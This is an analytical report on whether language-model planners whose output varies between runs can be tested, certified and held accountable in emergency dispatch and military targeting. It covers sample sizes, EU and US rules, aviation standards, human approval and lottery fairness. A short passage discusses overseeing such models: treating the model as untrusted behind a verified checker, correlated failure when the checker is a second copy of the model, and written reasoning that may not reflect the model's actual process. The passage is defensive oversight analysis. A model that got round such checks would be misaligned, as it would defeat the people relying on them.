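For each model, the slowest tenth of correct runs took up about 70% of the total solving time. A dispatch office that tested such a program only on typical days could therefore miss the rare request that takes far too long, so it needs a time limit and a simpler plan to fall back on.

In 56% of correct runs, waiting for the model to write the program took longer than building and solving the problem. The median wait ranged from 14 seconds to almost four minutes, depending on the model and its provider. If three incidents were waiting, a four-minute wait would delay each of them, adding 12 minutes of waiting in total. If the office reused a saved program, it would avoid that wait on every later request.

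A fast answer from a solver can also be wrong, for example if the program leaves out a constraint. Gurobi reported an optimal result for 4,602 of the programs, but 338 of those results (7%) did not match the correct value.

Larger problems give language models a better chance to save time, because solvers can take hours on them. *FrontierOR* (2026) contains 180 tasks from research papers, with a median of about 40,000 variables in the large cases. Each model wrote a program for each task, which then ran on five large cases. Claude Fable 5 did best:

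| | All 180 tasks | 50 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | 69% | 65% |
| Valid and no more than 1% worse than Gurobi's | 60% | 53% |
| Also at least as fast as Gurobi | 39% | 51% |

On the hard tasks, Claude Fable 5's programs produced fewer good plans but were faster than Gurobi more often, because Gurobi usually needed most or all of its one-hour limit.

Gurobi is an imperfect benchmark in this test. It ran on a single processor core, although it can use many. In 52% of the large cases, it did not prove its plan optimal within the hour, and in a typical one of these cases it could not rule out an improvement of around 24%. A plan within 1% of Gurobi's could therefore still be far from optimal.

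The timings also exclude the time spent writing the program, an omission that matters most for the best results in the study. On the hard tasks, letting models revise a program through 20 rounds of testing raised the share of cases that met all three conditions from 51% to 78%. Each round could take up to an hour of solving time, so the whole process might need most of a day. That is far too slow during an emergency, but an office could do it in advance for a type of problem it expects to face again.

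In an emergency, the office could run the saved program and a solver side by side and use the best valid plan found within a time limit. The delay rule helps set that limit. If the average wait is ten minutes, another minute of searching is worthwhile only if it is likely to shorten the waits by more than 10%.

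## Can a planner that varies be tested, certified and held to account?

Engineers can test a planner whose plans vary, and an office can record who approved each plan and on what information. Any planner, deterministic or not, has to be tested on many different requests for the test to be useful. The European and American rules closest to emergency dispatch and military planning require dependable performance rather than identical output. Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because a hurried reviewer can miss errors and usually sees only one of the plans the model could have written.

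### How many clean runs are enough?

Critics of planners that vary between runs argue that a passed test proves little if the next run may differ. They are right about small tests. If the crew planner produces an invalid plan in one run out of ten on average, it will pass a one-run test 90% of the time and a ten-run test 35% of the time.

The remedy is to run enough tests to put a limit on the failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

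$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three: after $n$ independent runs with no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A planner with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The rule does not give a 95% probability that this particular planner is below the limit, since that also depends on how good such planners usually are.

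The last column assumes 40 seconds per plan, one plan at a time:

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time to run them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3.3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 33 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 14 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 139 days |

An office can shorten these times by running many tests at once. Finding 300,000 realistic requests and judging the plans is harder. Software can check whether each incident has a crew, but if a person needs a minute per plan to decide whether the right patient came first, judging them all takes 5,000 hours.

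After one failure, the office can still use the test, but the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, so it would need about 474,000 runs to keep that limit below 1 in 100,000. The office also cannot keep adjusting the instructions and retesting until one version passes, because a planner that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a 300-run test. If the office tests ten versions this bad, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

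### Repeats are not new cases

Repeating one request many times measures how the planner handles that request. To learn how it handles requests in general, the office has to test different ones. The table compares two planners that each fail 1% of the time on average, and gives the chance that 300 test runs all succeed:

| Test | Fails at random in 1% of runs | Always fails on 1% of requests |
|---|---|---|
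| 300 runs of one request | 5% | 99% |
| Ten runs each of 30 requests | 5% | 74% |
| One run each of 300 requests | 5% | 5% |

Real planners fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate how much repeated runs are worth with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the total number of runs, $m$ is the number per request, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same request. In the telephone-triage test of GPT-5.2, only ten of the 50 cases had both right and wrong answers among their ten runs. Even if the runs split evenly in all ten cases, $\rho$ was about 0.75. The 500 runs were therefore worth no more than about 65 separate cases for estimating average accuracy.

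A deterministic planner is the extreme case in the right-hand column. Repeating a request to it gives no new information, so, like a varying planner, it needs 300 different requests to support a limit of 1 in 100. Testing every possible request is impractical even for three crews and three incidents, because if each of the nine travel times can be any whole number of minutes from 1 to 30, there are about 20 trillion possible tables. Programmers can avoid testing every request to a small solver by inspecting its code or proving that it compares all six plans correctly, but they cannot do that with a language model.

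The limit also applies only to the mix of requests in the test. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents have no fixed distribution of demands for calculating a failure rate, because they may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. A dispatch office has a narrower job and years of past calls, but the rare calls may be the ones that matter most. If major incidents make up 1% of 300,000 test requests, the test includes only 3,000 of them, enough to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for those incidents.

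Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. When the model, the instructions or a tool changes, they recommend retesting whatever the change affects. An office that handles 100 requests a day would take more than eight years to accumulate 300,000 runs in normal service. The model's provider would probably retire it long before then, so most of the evidence has to come from simulated or past requests.

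Testing the planner and its checker separately can greatly reduce the work. The chance that a bad plan reaches the crews is

$$P(\text{bad plan}) \times P(\text{checker misses it} \mid \text{bad plan})$$

If the planner produces no bad plans in 300 requests and the checker catches all of 300 bad plans, the planner's chance of producing a bad plan and the checker's chance of missing one are each below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The rate of bad plans that get past the checker is then below about 1 in 10,000. Showing this directly would take 30,000 requests. Confidence in the combined limit may be as low as 90%, because either of the two limits could be wrong. The 300 bad plans also have to resemble the planner's actual errors. This matters most if the checker is a second copy of the model. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents using the same model often fail together.

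### Keeping, repeating and explaining a plan

Another objection is that investigators cannot reconstruct a decision if the planner may write something different when they ask again. Suppose the crews follow A1 B3 C2, and the caller at incident 2 later asks why help took 9 minutes when another plan would have taken 8. An investigator might ask:

| Question | What the office needs | Effect of variation |
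|---|---|---|
| What plan did the crews follow? | The saved plan | None |
| Would the planner write it again? | The full input and the same model, software and random numbers | Exact repetition may be impossible |
| Why did it write this plan? | Tests that change one input at a time, and comparisons with other plans | Each test needs many runs |

A useful record would contain:

- the request and everything the software added to it, including instructions, documents and travel times at that moment
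- the model version, settings, seed and software version
- the model's full output and the result of every automatic check
- the plan the crews received
- who approved it, what they saw, how long they took and what they changed

An investigator can answer the first question from the saved plan, whether or not the planner is deterministic. If the shares in the ten runs are the planner's true probabilities, rerunning the request once has a 30% chance of producing A1 B3 C2. A different result would not show that the record was false. A hundred reruns would show roughly how unusual the plan was, if the model was still available. An office reviews a human dispatcher's decision without being able to rerun it, relying on the log and the dispatcher's account.

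Exact replay helps engineers find faults, but it doesn't explain the plan. Pan and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its conclusion, and a replay would only reproduce the same text. An auditor can still justify the plan without explaining it, by adding up the travel times and showing that no other assignment has a lower total. If the software chose at random between two tied plans, the extra minute was due to chance.

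*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it does not require that their runs be replayable. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric systems, so a dispatch office has to work out which events are relevant.

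*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what and how people exercised oversight. In the crew example, such a log might record that a dispatcher clicked "approve" but not whether the screen displayed the note about the river. The office would know who was formally responsible, but not whether that person could have prevented the mistake.

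### What the law requires

A planner can behave predictably within set bounds without always producing identical output. The objection that safety rules demand determinism confuses these two properties. Identical output would mean that the crew planner returns A1 B2 C3 every time. Bounded, predictable behaviour might mean that it takes less than a minute to return a valid plan totalling under 20 minutes, and otherwise hands the request to a dispatcher. A planner that alternated between the two 18-minute plans could satisfy only the second requirement.

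The EU's AI Act covers the crew planner. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes dispatching police, firefighters and medical aid or setting priorities among them. The European Commission's *Essential Services* counts a system that recommends where to send staff during a wildfire as high-risk, even though it only supports human decisions. A system that just transcribes emergency calls is not considered high-risk.

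The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The consistency requirement applies to those levels of performance, so a planner whose share of valid plans fell from 98% to 90% after an update would more clearly be a problem than one that alternated between two equally good plans. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art.

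Article 15 partly addresses variation by requiring systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and "inconsistencies" that arise within them. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A regulator could reasonably ask what happens when two runs give different answers about who gets help first. Providers must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. If a planner's output varies, an accuracy figure from a single run of each test would be unreliable unless the tests covered enough different requests to average out the variation.

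These duties do not yet apply. Under a 2026 European Union amendment, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including dispatch, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products. A system already in service on the relevant date normally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities, which would include most dispatch offices, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

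The technical standards that would define "appropriate" more precisely are also late. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the only harmonised standard published so far for high-risk systems concerns quality management. There is not yet an official European limit on how often a dispatch planner may produce different plans from the same input.

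The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. For weapons, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing that gives enough confidence that a system will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments". A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. People must be able to understand and audit its technology and data, and must retest it after changes.

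These policies limit what a weapon may do, but they do not require it to choose the same permitted action every time. A system that attacked the wrong target would fail to function as anticipated, whether it did so on one run in a thousand or on every run.

The directive may not apply to a language-model planner. It excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only drafts plans for staff probably falls outside it, even if those plans lead to strikes. The boundary is in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of agreement on the meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap.

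### What aviation and industrial standards require

Rabanser and colleagues go further than the legal texts, writing that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "requires deterministic execution of flight-critical software". In their main table, they attribute this to a 2010 document from SAE International, an engineering association. In their appendix, they attribute it to DO-178C, the standard guidance on aircraft software, from a different organisation, RTCA. The FAA accepts DO-178C as one way of meeting its rules but allows others.

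DO-178C sets objectives for how developers specify, write and verify software, with more objectives where a failure would be more serious. Developers have to trace requirements to code and tests, and examine properties such as the longest time the program can take to run. These objectives strongly favour predictable programs, so the resulting software can usually be called deterministic. Determinism is not enough to meet the objectives, however, because a program that gave the same answer every time would still fail if nobody could trace its behaviour to a requirement.

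A language model would struggle to gain certification even with batch-invariant kernels and a fixed seed, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers and no engineer can say which of them implement the rule of one crew per incident. Statistical testing does not solve this, since DO-178C does not treat completing its objectives as proof of a particular software failure rate.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency takes a different approach in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, then show that the trained model performs well across them and stays stable when inputs change slightly. These requirements are much closer to bounding behaviour than to demanding identical output. However, the paper mainly covers models trained for specific tasks, and its approach would be hard to apply to a general-purpose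 language model.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, assigns safety functions to four levels of integrity. Rabanser and colleagues say the strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. For functions that are rarely needed, the standard's band for that level runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, so their figure is ten times stricter than the actual limit. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the standard instead limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

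IEC 61508 allows some statistical evidence, and one of its annexes describes how to assess existing software from its record of failure-free operation. But its software part recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the three strictest safety integrity levels. Like DO-178C, the standard is a much greater obstacle to using language models at all than to varying output.

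The strictest target Rabanser and colleagues mention is aviation's, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers therefore also have to rely on analysis, redundancy and strict development methods.

Those methods suggest a way to use a model without certifying it. Engineers can develop a small checker to a high standard, treat the model as untrusted, and let a plan through only if the checker approves it. Rabanser and colleagues list this among the open questions for agents. It would work for rules that software can test, such as one crew per incident, but not for a need that nobody has written down, such as the boat for the river rescue.

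### Can human approval make up for variation?

If a person approves every plan, the variation seems to matter less, since the crews carry out only approved plans. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls for some supervision of this kind, requiring that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use.

Approval protects people only if the reviewer can recognise a bad plan in the time available. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in ten is invalid, and a dispatcher catches 80% of invalid plans in a minute but only 40% in ten seconds. The dispatcher would then approve an invalid plan for 2% of requests when given a minute, and for 6% when given ten seconds. A limit on the planner's failure rate is therefore still necessary even when a person approves each plan.

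People tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, a problem called automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that the AI Act mentions it explicitly and requires providers to enable awareness of it. Awareness may not help much if a dispatcher has approved 500 good plans in a row and the next one, worded just as confidently, sends crew B to two incidents at once.

The job is harder when the dispatcher sees only one plan, because one plan shows almost nothing about how the planner usually behaves. A dispatcher who sees A1 B3 C2 can confirm that it is valid and perhaps that its total is 18 minutes, but cannot tell that most runs would have sent crew B to incident 2, or that one run in ten would have been invalid.

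Showing a second run would reveal some of this. If plans occurred in the same proportions as in the ten runs, the two plans would differ for 64% of requests, and the software could display only the difference, such as crews B and C changing places. The runs can happen at the same time, but comparing the plans takes attention. If each comparison takes 20 seconds, it adds a minute of total waiting across the three incidents, which isn't worthwhile when the plans are equally good. The software could show the second plan only when the two differ by more than a set amount, or when they imply different readings of the request.

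Military planners face this problem at a much larger scale. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven system to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If a careful review took five minutes, 1,000 targets would take 83 hours to review, so finishing within the day would require at least four reviewers at all times. The paper also cites a figure of 5,000 targets in a day, which would require at least 18 reviewers.

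Kane and Chaudhry worry that precise coordinates and fluent recommendations will make operators defer too readily. They also criticise a Pentagon requirement to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to learn how each one fails. They argue that testing once and then deploying indefinitely no longer works, because generative models do many tasks and change constantly.

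They do not blame variation between runs for any incident in the campaign. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists seven incidents from several conflicts that he attributes to automation or AI. The causes he gives include mistaken identification and wrong coordinates, but not a system answering the same request differently. The list mixes AI with older automation, so it provides little evidence about language models.

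Regulators may find it hard to tell whether human approval is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address a requirement for effective human oversight. If a log shows that a dispatcher approved every plan, the plans may all have been good, or the dispatcher may never have read them.

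An office can measure how often reviewers catch bad plans by planting some in training exercises. By the rule of three, if reviewers catch all of 30 planted errors, they probably miss fewer than 10% of errors like those. Showing that they miss fewer than 1% would require them to catch all of 300. The exercises need the same screens, workload and time limits as a real emergency, since a reviewer who catches every error in a quiet classroom may catch far fewer with three callers waiting.

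## Is it defensible for a high-stakes allocation to depend on chance?

Chance can be a fair way to choose between people whose claims are equal, but a language model's random sampling is a poor substitute for a lottery. Its odds are unknown, they can change with the wording of the request, and chance still affects the choice when one person's need is plainly greater. Human dispatchers' decisions also vary, sometimes more than a model's.

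A random choice between the two 18-minute crew plans can decide which caller waits an extra minute. The caller at incident 2 waits 8 minutes under the first plan and 9 under the second, while the caller at incident 3 waits 6 minutes under the first and 5 under the second.

If the office thinks a minute is worth the same to both callers, the travel times give no reason to favour either of them. But an office might consider the first plan fairer because the caller at incident 2 waits longer either way. In that case the plans aren't really tied, and a fixed rule can choose the first one every time.

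### Treating like cases alike

The usual objection to choosing by chance is that like cases should be treated alike. If the same three incidents happened on Monday and again on Friday, the caller at incident 2 might wait 8 minutes the first time and 9 the second, and the office could give no reason for the difference.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes this kind of variation among doctors, judges and inspectors. In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein call it a source of injustice as well as error. They cite a study of judges in which the average sentence was seven years, but the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

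A fixed rule may treat people unequally even when it is applied consistently. Suppose an office has 200 ties a year between the same two districts, and the loser of each tie loses a minute. A solver that keeps the first plan it finds might always favour the district that comes first alphabetically, so the other would lose all 200 minutes. If a coin toss settled each tie, each district would lose about 100 minutes, and rarely more than 114. If the districts took turns, each would lose exactly 100.

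### The case for a lottery

The philosopher John Broome defended lotteries in his 1990 article "Fairness". His theory concerns claims, which are reasons for giving people something because it is owed to them. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, for Broome, fairness requires equal treatment of equal claims. If two people have equal claims to something that only one can have, the only perfectly fair outcome is that neither gets it. A lottery is second best because it gives them equal chances but an unequal result.

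Broome treats fairness as one consideration among several, which the benefit of helping someone can outweigh, so he does not conclude that people should waste a good for the sake of equal treatment. Holding back both crews would treat the callers at incidents 2 and 3 equally, but it would be absurd. A draw between the two plans would give each caller the same chance of the extra minute and still send help to both.

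Broome also thinks that a slightly weaker claim should get a slightly smaller chance instead of none. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, turn this into a weighted lottery. If person $i$ has a claim of strength $c_i$, the chance of winning is

$$w_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

Their example is a kidney that could go to a patient with a 51% chance of survival or one with a 49% chance. Always choosing the first patient gives the second no chance of getting the kidney because of a two-point difference. The weighted lottery would lower the average chance of survival only from 51% to about 50%.

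The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. In Jain and colleagues' version of the objection, one patient has a 99% chance of survival, the other has a 1% chance, and the second might win. That would happen only once in 100 draws, so the average chance of survival again falls by only about a percentage point. The drop is much larger when the gap between patients is moderate. With chances of 75% and 25%, the lottery would lower average survival from 75% to 62.5%.

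Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery, which gives some resources directly to the people with the strongest claims and holds a draw only among those near the cutoff. In their simulations, allocating half the resources by draw reduced the expected benefit by less than five percentage points. In the crew problem, both 18-minute plans send crew A to incident 1, so a partial lottery would decide only where crews B and C go.

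A second argument is that the scores are only estimates, so a small difference between two people may be an error. Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help the quarter of people most likely to stay out of work for a year. They trained 11 models on different random halves of the training data. Anyone whom all the models ranked in the top quarter got a place, and a weighted draw decided who got the rest. For one type of model, the draw allocated 32% of the places, but the share of chosen people who did stay out of work fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

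The argument for lotteries does not extend to every decision. Jain and colleagues reject randomising criminal verdicts because a court has to judge each defendant on the facts, not in comparison with others. Emergency work includes both kinds of decision. Choosing which of two equally ill patients gets the first crew is a comparative decision, but assessing how ill each patient is means judging facts. In the disaster-triage experiment, GPT-4 sometimes labelled the same patient both "immediate" and "dead or not expected to survive". Lotteries offer no justification for that inconsistency, because it concerns the patient's condition.

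### The same arbitrary rule everywhere

Jain and colleagues build on work by Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is often not a moral wrong. If one lender rejects a good applicant for a silly reason, it has made a bad business decision, but the applicant can apply to another lender. This becomes a moral problem when many lenders use the same model and the applicant has nowhere else to apply.

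Jain and colleagues measure this with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects. Suppose ten lenders each reject half of all qualified applicants. If their decisions are independent, all ten reject about one applicant in 1,000. If they use the same deterministic model, all ten reject the same 500. In one simulation with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery reduced the exclusion rate by over 20% and the expected benefit by only 2%.

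The first half of Creel and Hellman's argument doesn't apply well to dispatch, because an emergency service owes its callers more than a lender owes its applicants, and someone whose house is on fire can't try one service after another. The second half does apply, because the same people may call the same service many times.

Suppose 100 people each call five times over several years, and 10% of the calls, or about 50, go badly. If the errors are random, about 41 people have at least one bad call, but probably nobody has five. If the planner always fails the same ten people, perhaps because it misreads their addresses, each of them has five bad calls.

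Randomness in the planner would spread these errors across patients only if the planner sometimes handled the same cases correctly. Most of GPT-5.2's errors in the telephone-triage test recurred on every run, so sampling would not have helped those patients. Creel and Hellman recommend choosing at random among several different models, which may make errors on different people.

### Why sampling is not a designed lottery

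A fair draw between the two 18-minute plans would give each a 50% chance and exclude every other plan. In ten runs, the crew planner wrote one of the two five times, the other three times, and an invalid plan once. No caller's claim justifies a one-in-ten chance of an invalid plan.

A language model's odds are also the wrong basis for an allocation, because they depend on which words the model is likely to write next. Listing the crews in another order could change the odds without changing anyone's need. In the Swiss example, by contrast, a person's chance depended on how many separately trained models ranked that person in the top quarter.

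Telling the model to choose at random doesn't solve this. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, for random numbers from 15 stated distributions. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of them failed to match any of the distributions over 1,000 requests.

One test required models to output 1 with a probability of 70% and 0 otherwise. Five of the models had an error of 0.32, where 0 is perfect, which is about what a model would get by answering 1 every time. If a model ran a 70:30 lottery this way, the person with the 30% chance would never win.

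Models did somewhat better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in one answer, because they could adjust later numbers to balance earlier ones. But the best model still matched only six of the 15 distributions, and the method is impractical for emergencies because they don't arrive in such large batches.

The bias also appeared when Zhao and colleagues had six models write multiple-choice questions and place the correct answer at random among A, B, C and D. GPT-4o put it at B 47% of the time and at D less than 6% of the time. If the letters had stood for four callers with equal claims, the caller at D would have had a less than 6% chance of being chosen instead of 25%. The paper also cites earlier work by Xiao and colleagues, who found that a model's coin tosses depended heavily on how the request was phrased, even when the request stated the odds.

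*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reduces the bias by having the model accept or reject proposed coin tosses. A dispatch office could more simply use conventional software to find the tied plans, draw a random number and save the result, so that anyone can later check what the odds were.

### Do people vary more?

How a human dispatcher treats a caller also depends partly on chance. Sibony and Sunstein divide variation in judgement into three kinds. Level noise occurs when some dispatchers rate every call as more urgent than their colleagues do. Pattern noise, often the largest of the three, occurs when two dispatchers rank the same calls differently, perhaps because one worries more about chest pain and the other about children. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgement from day to day, for instance because of tiredness.

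Repeating a request to one model is most like giving one person the same case twice. Kahneman's examples suggest that people can be quite inconsistent when this happens. When software developers estimated the time for the same task on two days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. The correlation between pathologists' two ratings of the same biopsies was 0.61. Neither task is triage, though, so these figures only show that skilled people can disagree with themselves.

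There is more evidence on how different people judge the same patient. In *A Method for Reviewing the Accuracy and Reliability of a Five-Level Triage* (Howlett and Atkinson, 2012), a specially trained nurse reassessed about 5,900 patients from their charts, and her rating differed from the original nurse's for about 18% of them. In *Inter-rater agreement of the triagesystem RETTS-HEV* (Nissen, Kirkegaard and colleagues, 2013), two nurses assessed each of 146 patients at the same time. *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* gave 69 Swiss nurses the same 30 written cases.

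The closest match for models is *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models 50 written cases three times each. Specialists classified each answer as advising emergency care, an ordinary appointment or staying at home. The respiratory study of three chatbots also compared levels of urgency between its two rounds. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means about as much agreement as chance would produce.

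| Comparison | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Different nurses (Howlett and Atkinson) | About 5,900 real charts, five levels | 0.60 |
| Different nurses (Nissen and colleagues) | 146 patients in person, five levels | 0.60 |
| Different nurses (*Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability*) | 30 written cases | 0.78 |
| One model repeated (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency*) | 150 written questions, five levels | 0.69 to 0.86 |
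| One model repeated (Cai and colleagues) | 50 written cases, three levels | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The measures differ. Howlett and Atkinson's 0.60 includes partial credit for near misses, and without it the figure is about 0.49. Three levels also leave less room for disagreement than five. Written cases are tidier than real patients, so the Swiss nurses' 0.78 is the fairest human benchmark for these model tests.

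By that benchmark, a current model's repeated answers agree about as well as different nurses' answers do, and sometimes better. This doesn't show that a model is as consistent as one nurse would be, because the answers of a nurse who repeated the cases would vary only through occasion noise. The respiratory chatbots may also have changed between rounds, which were several days apart. Agreement also varied widely with the model and prompt in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, from 0.32 to a perfect 1.00 when models scored the same clinical summaries five times.

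The relevant comparison depends on what the model replaces. Callers cannot choose their dispatcher, so the decision they get depends partly on who takes the call. An office's decisions would probably vary less if one model replaced 20 dispatchers, but they might vary more if it replaced only the judgement of one experienced dispatcher.

Whether a model agrees with a person is separate from whether it is repeatable. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with physicians on 39,375 patients, and the best agreement was only about 0.47. A model with that score could still give the same answer every time for the same patient.

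Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, found an agreement of 0.78 between ChatGPT and emergency physicians, but only 0.41 between those physicians and senior consultants. The consultants saw only 21 cases, all chosen because ChatGPT and the physician had disagreed, so these figures don't show that physicians agree with ChatGPT more than with one another.

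Jain and colleagues do not accept human inconsistency as a substitute for a designed lottery. Human errors are not spread in proportion to the claims of the people affected, and social bias can concentrate those errors on the same groups. That objection applies equally to a language model's sampling. Comparing a planner with human decision-makers can show that it is no worse than current practice, but the comparison does not make the variation in either one fair.

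### More accurate but less repeatable

A planner can be more accurate than a dispatcher and still vary more from run to run. Sibony and Sunstein explain that bias, the average error, and noise contribute to total error in the same way. In the usual notation,

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Suppose one system always underestimates travel times by 4 minutes, while another is right on average but has a standard deviation of 3 minutes between runs. The first is repeatable, but its mean squared error is 16, compared with 9 for the second. Averaging nine independent runs would reduce the second system's error to 1 and leave the first system's at 16.

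If the more accurate planner is less repeatable, choosing the more repeatable one gives more people bad plans so that everyone is treated the same. That resembles withholding the kidney from both patients, and Broome himself holds that a large enough benefit can outweigh fairness. The office should generally use the more accurate planner and then reduce its variation, provided that its accuracy holds for the most serious calls and not just on average.

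Cai and colleagues' results show why that condition matters. Qwen 3.8-MAX was the most accurate model, at 94%, but Ant Afu was the most repeatable, giving the same advice on all three runs in 96% of cases. The differences in accuracy between individual models were not statistically significant. But Claude Opus 4.8 failed to recommend emergency care in five of its 75 runs on emergency cases. These failures involved three patients, and at least two of them got the right advice on another run, so whether the model advised those patients to seek emergency care depended on chance.

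Sibony and Sunstein describe algorithms as free of noise because the same inputs should give the same outputs. This is true of a solver, but not of a language model that samples its answers. An office that uses one model for every decision removes the differences between its dispatchers, but some random variation remains, and the model's bias affects every decision.

### Random methods that engineers already accept

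Engineers have used random algorithms in serious work for decades. One common example is sampling-based motion planning, which finds a path for a robot arm or vehicle around obstacles. A rapidly exploring random tree, for instance, works as follows:

1. The program picks a random position that the robot could be in.
2. It finds the nearest position already in its tree of reachable positions and takes a small step from there towards the new one.
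3. If the step doesn't hit an obstacle, the program adds it to the tree.
4. It repeats this until the tree reaches the goal.

Two runs may produce quite different paths, but randomness cannot make the program accept a step that its collision check rejects. Mathematicians have proved that, if a path with some clearance exists, the chance of not finding one approaches zero as the number of samples grows. The program draws positions from a known distribution, and an engineer can replay a run by fixing the seed.

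A language-model planner with a good checker has some of this protection, but no comparable proof. It may give the best plan so little probability that further sampling will not find it. Its checker may also miss something important. A collision check covers most of what can go wrong with a path, but a check that each incident has one crew does not detect that only one crew has a boat.

Security patrols use chance for a different reason. Since 2007, Los Angeles International Airport has used software called ARMOR to randomise its checkpoints and dog patrols, because an attacker could learn a fixed schedule. ARMOR sets the odds by solving a mathematical game in which the attacker watches the patrols before choosing a target.

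Suppose one patrol has to cover two terminals. An attack is worth 2 to the attacker at terminal 1, 1 at terminal 2, and nothing wherever the patrol is. If the patrol guards terminal 1 with probability $p$, the attacker can expect $2(1-p)$ at terminal 1 and $p$ at terminal 2. The best defence makes these equal, which gives $p = 2/3$:

| How often the patrol guards terminal 1 | Attacker's best expected gain |
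|---|---|
| Always | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 |
| 67% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

The odds have to be right, and an even coin toss is no better here than guarding terminal 1 every day. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a language model is a bad tool for producing the right odds. Five models may have answered 1 every time when they should have done so 70% of the time. A patrol planner that did the same would always guard terminal 1, even if it had been given the correct odds. Conventional software should calculate the odds and make the draw.

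### When variety helps and when it harms

Unpredictability is useful only against someone trying to exploit the plan. Nobody at incident 2 is trying to outwit the dispatcher, so this argument for using chance does not apply to ordinary rescue work. It might apply to a police operation or a convoy that could be ambushed.

Variety also helps when a person wants several options. A commander who sees three different plans may notice a possibility or a risk that no single plan shows. Kahneman made a similar distinction in an interview with The Conversation, saying that "noise is the variability where you don't want it", while diversity of opinion can be valuable in other settings.

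Repeated sampling is an inefficient way to get those options. The crew planner's ten runs produced only three different valid plans. A solver could produce more useful alternatives by minimising the total wait in one plan and the longest wait in another, so the commander would know why the plans differed.

Some variety can also help an organisation learn. If an office always sends the crew with the fastest recorded times, it may never discover that another crew has become faster. Jain and colleagues mention this benefit for employers who would otherwise keep choosing the same kinds of candidate. An emergency service can best try other crews when the expected waits are almost equal, or in exercises.

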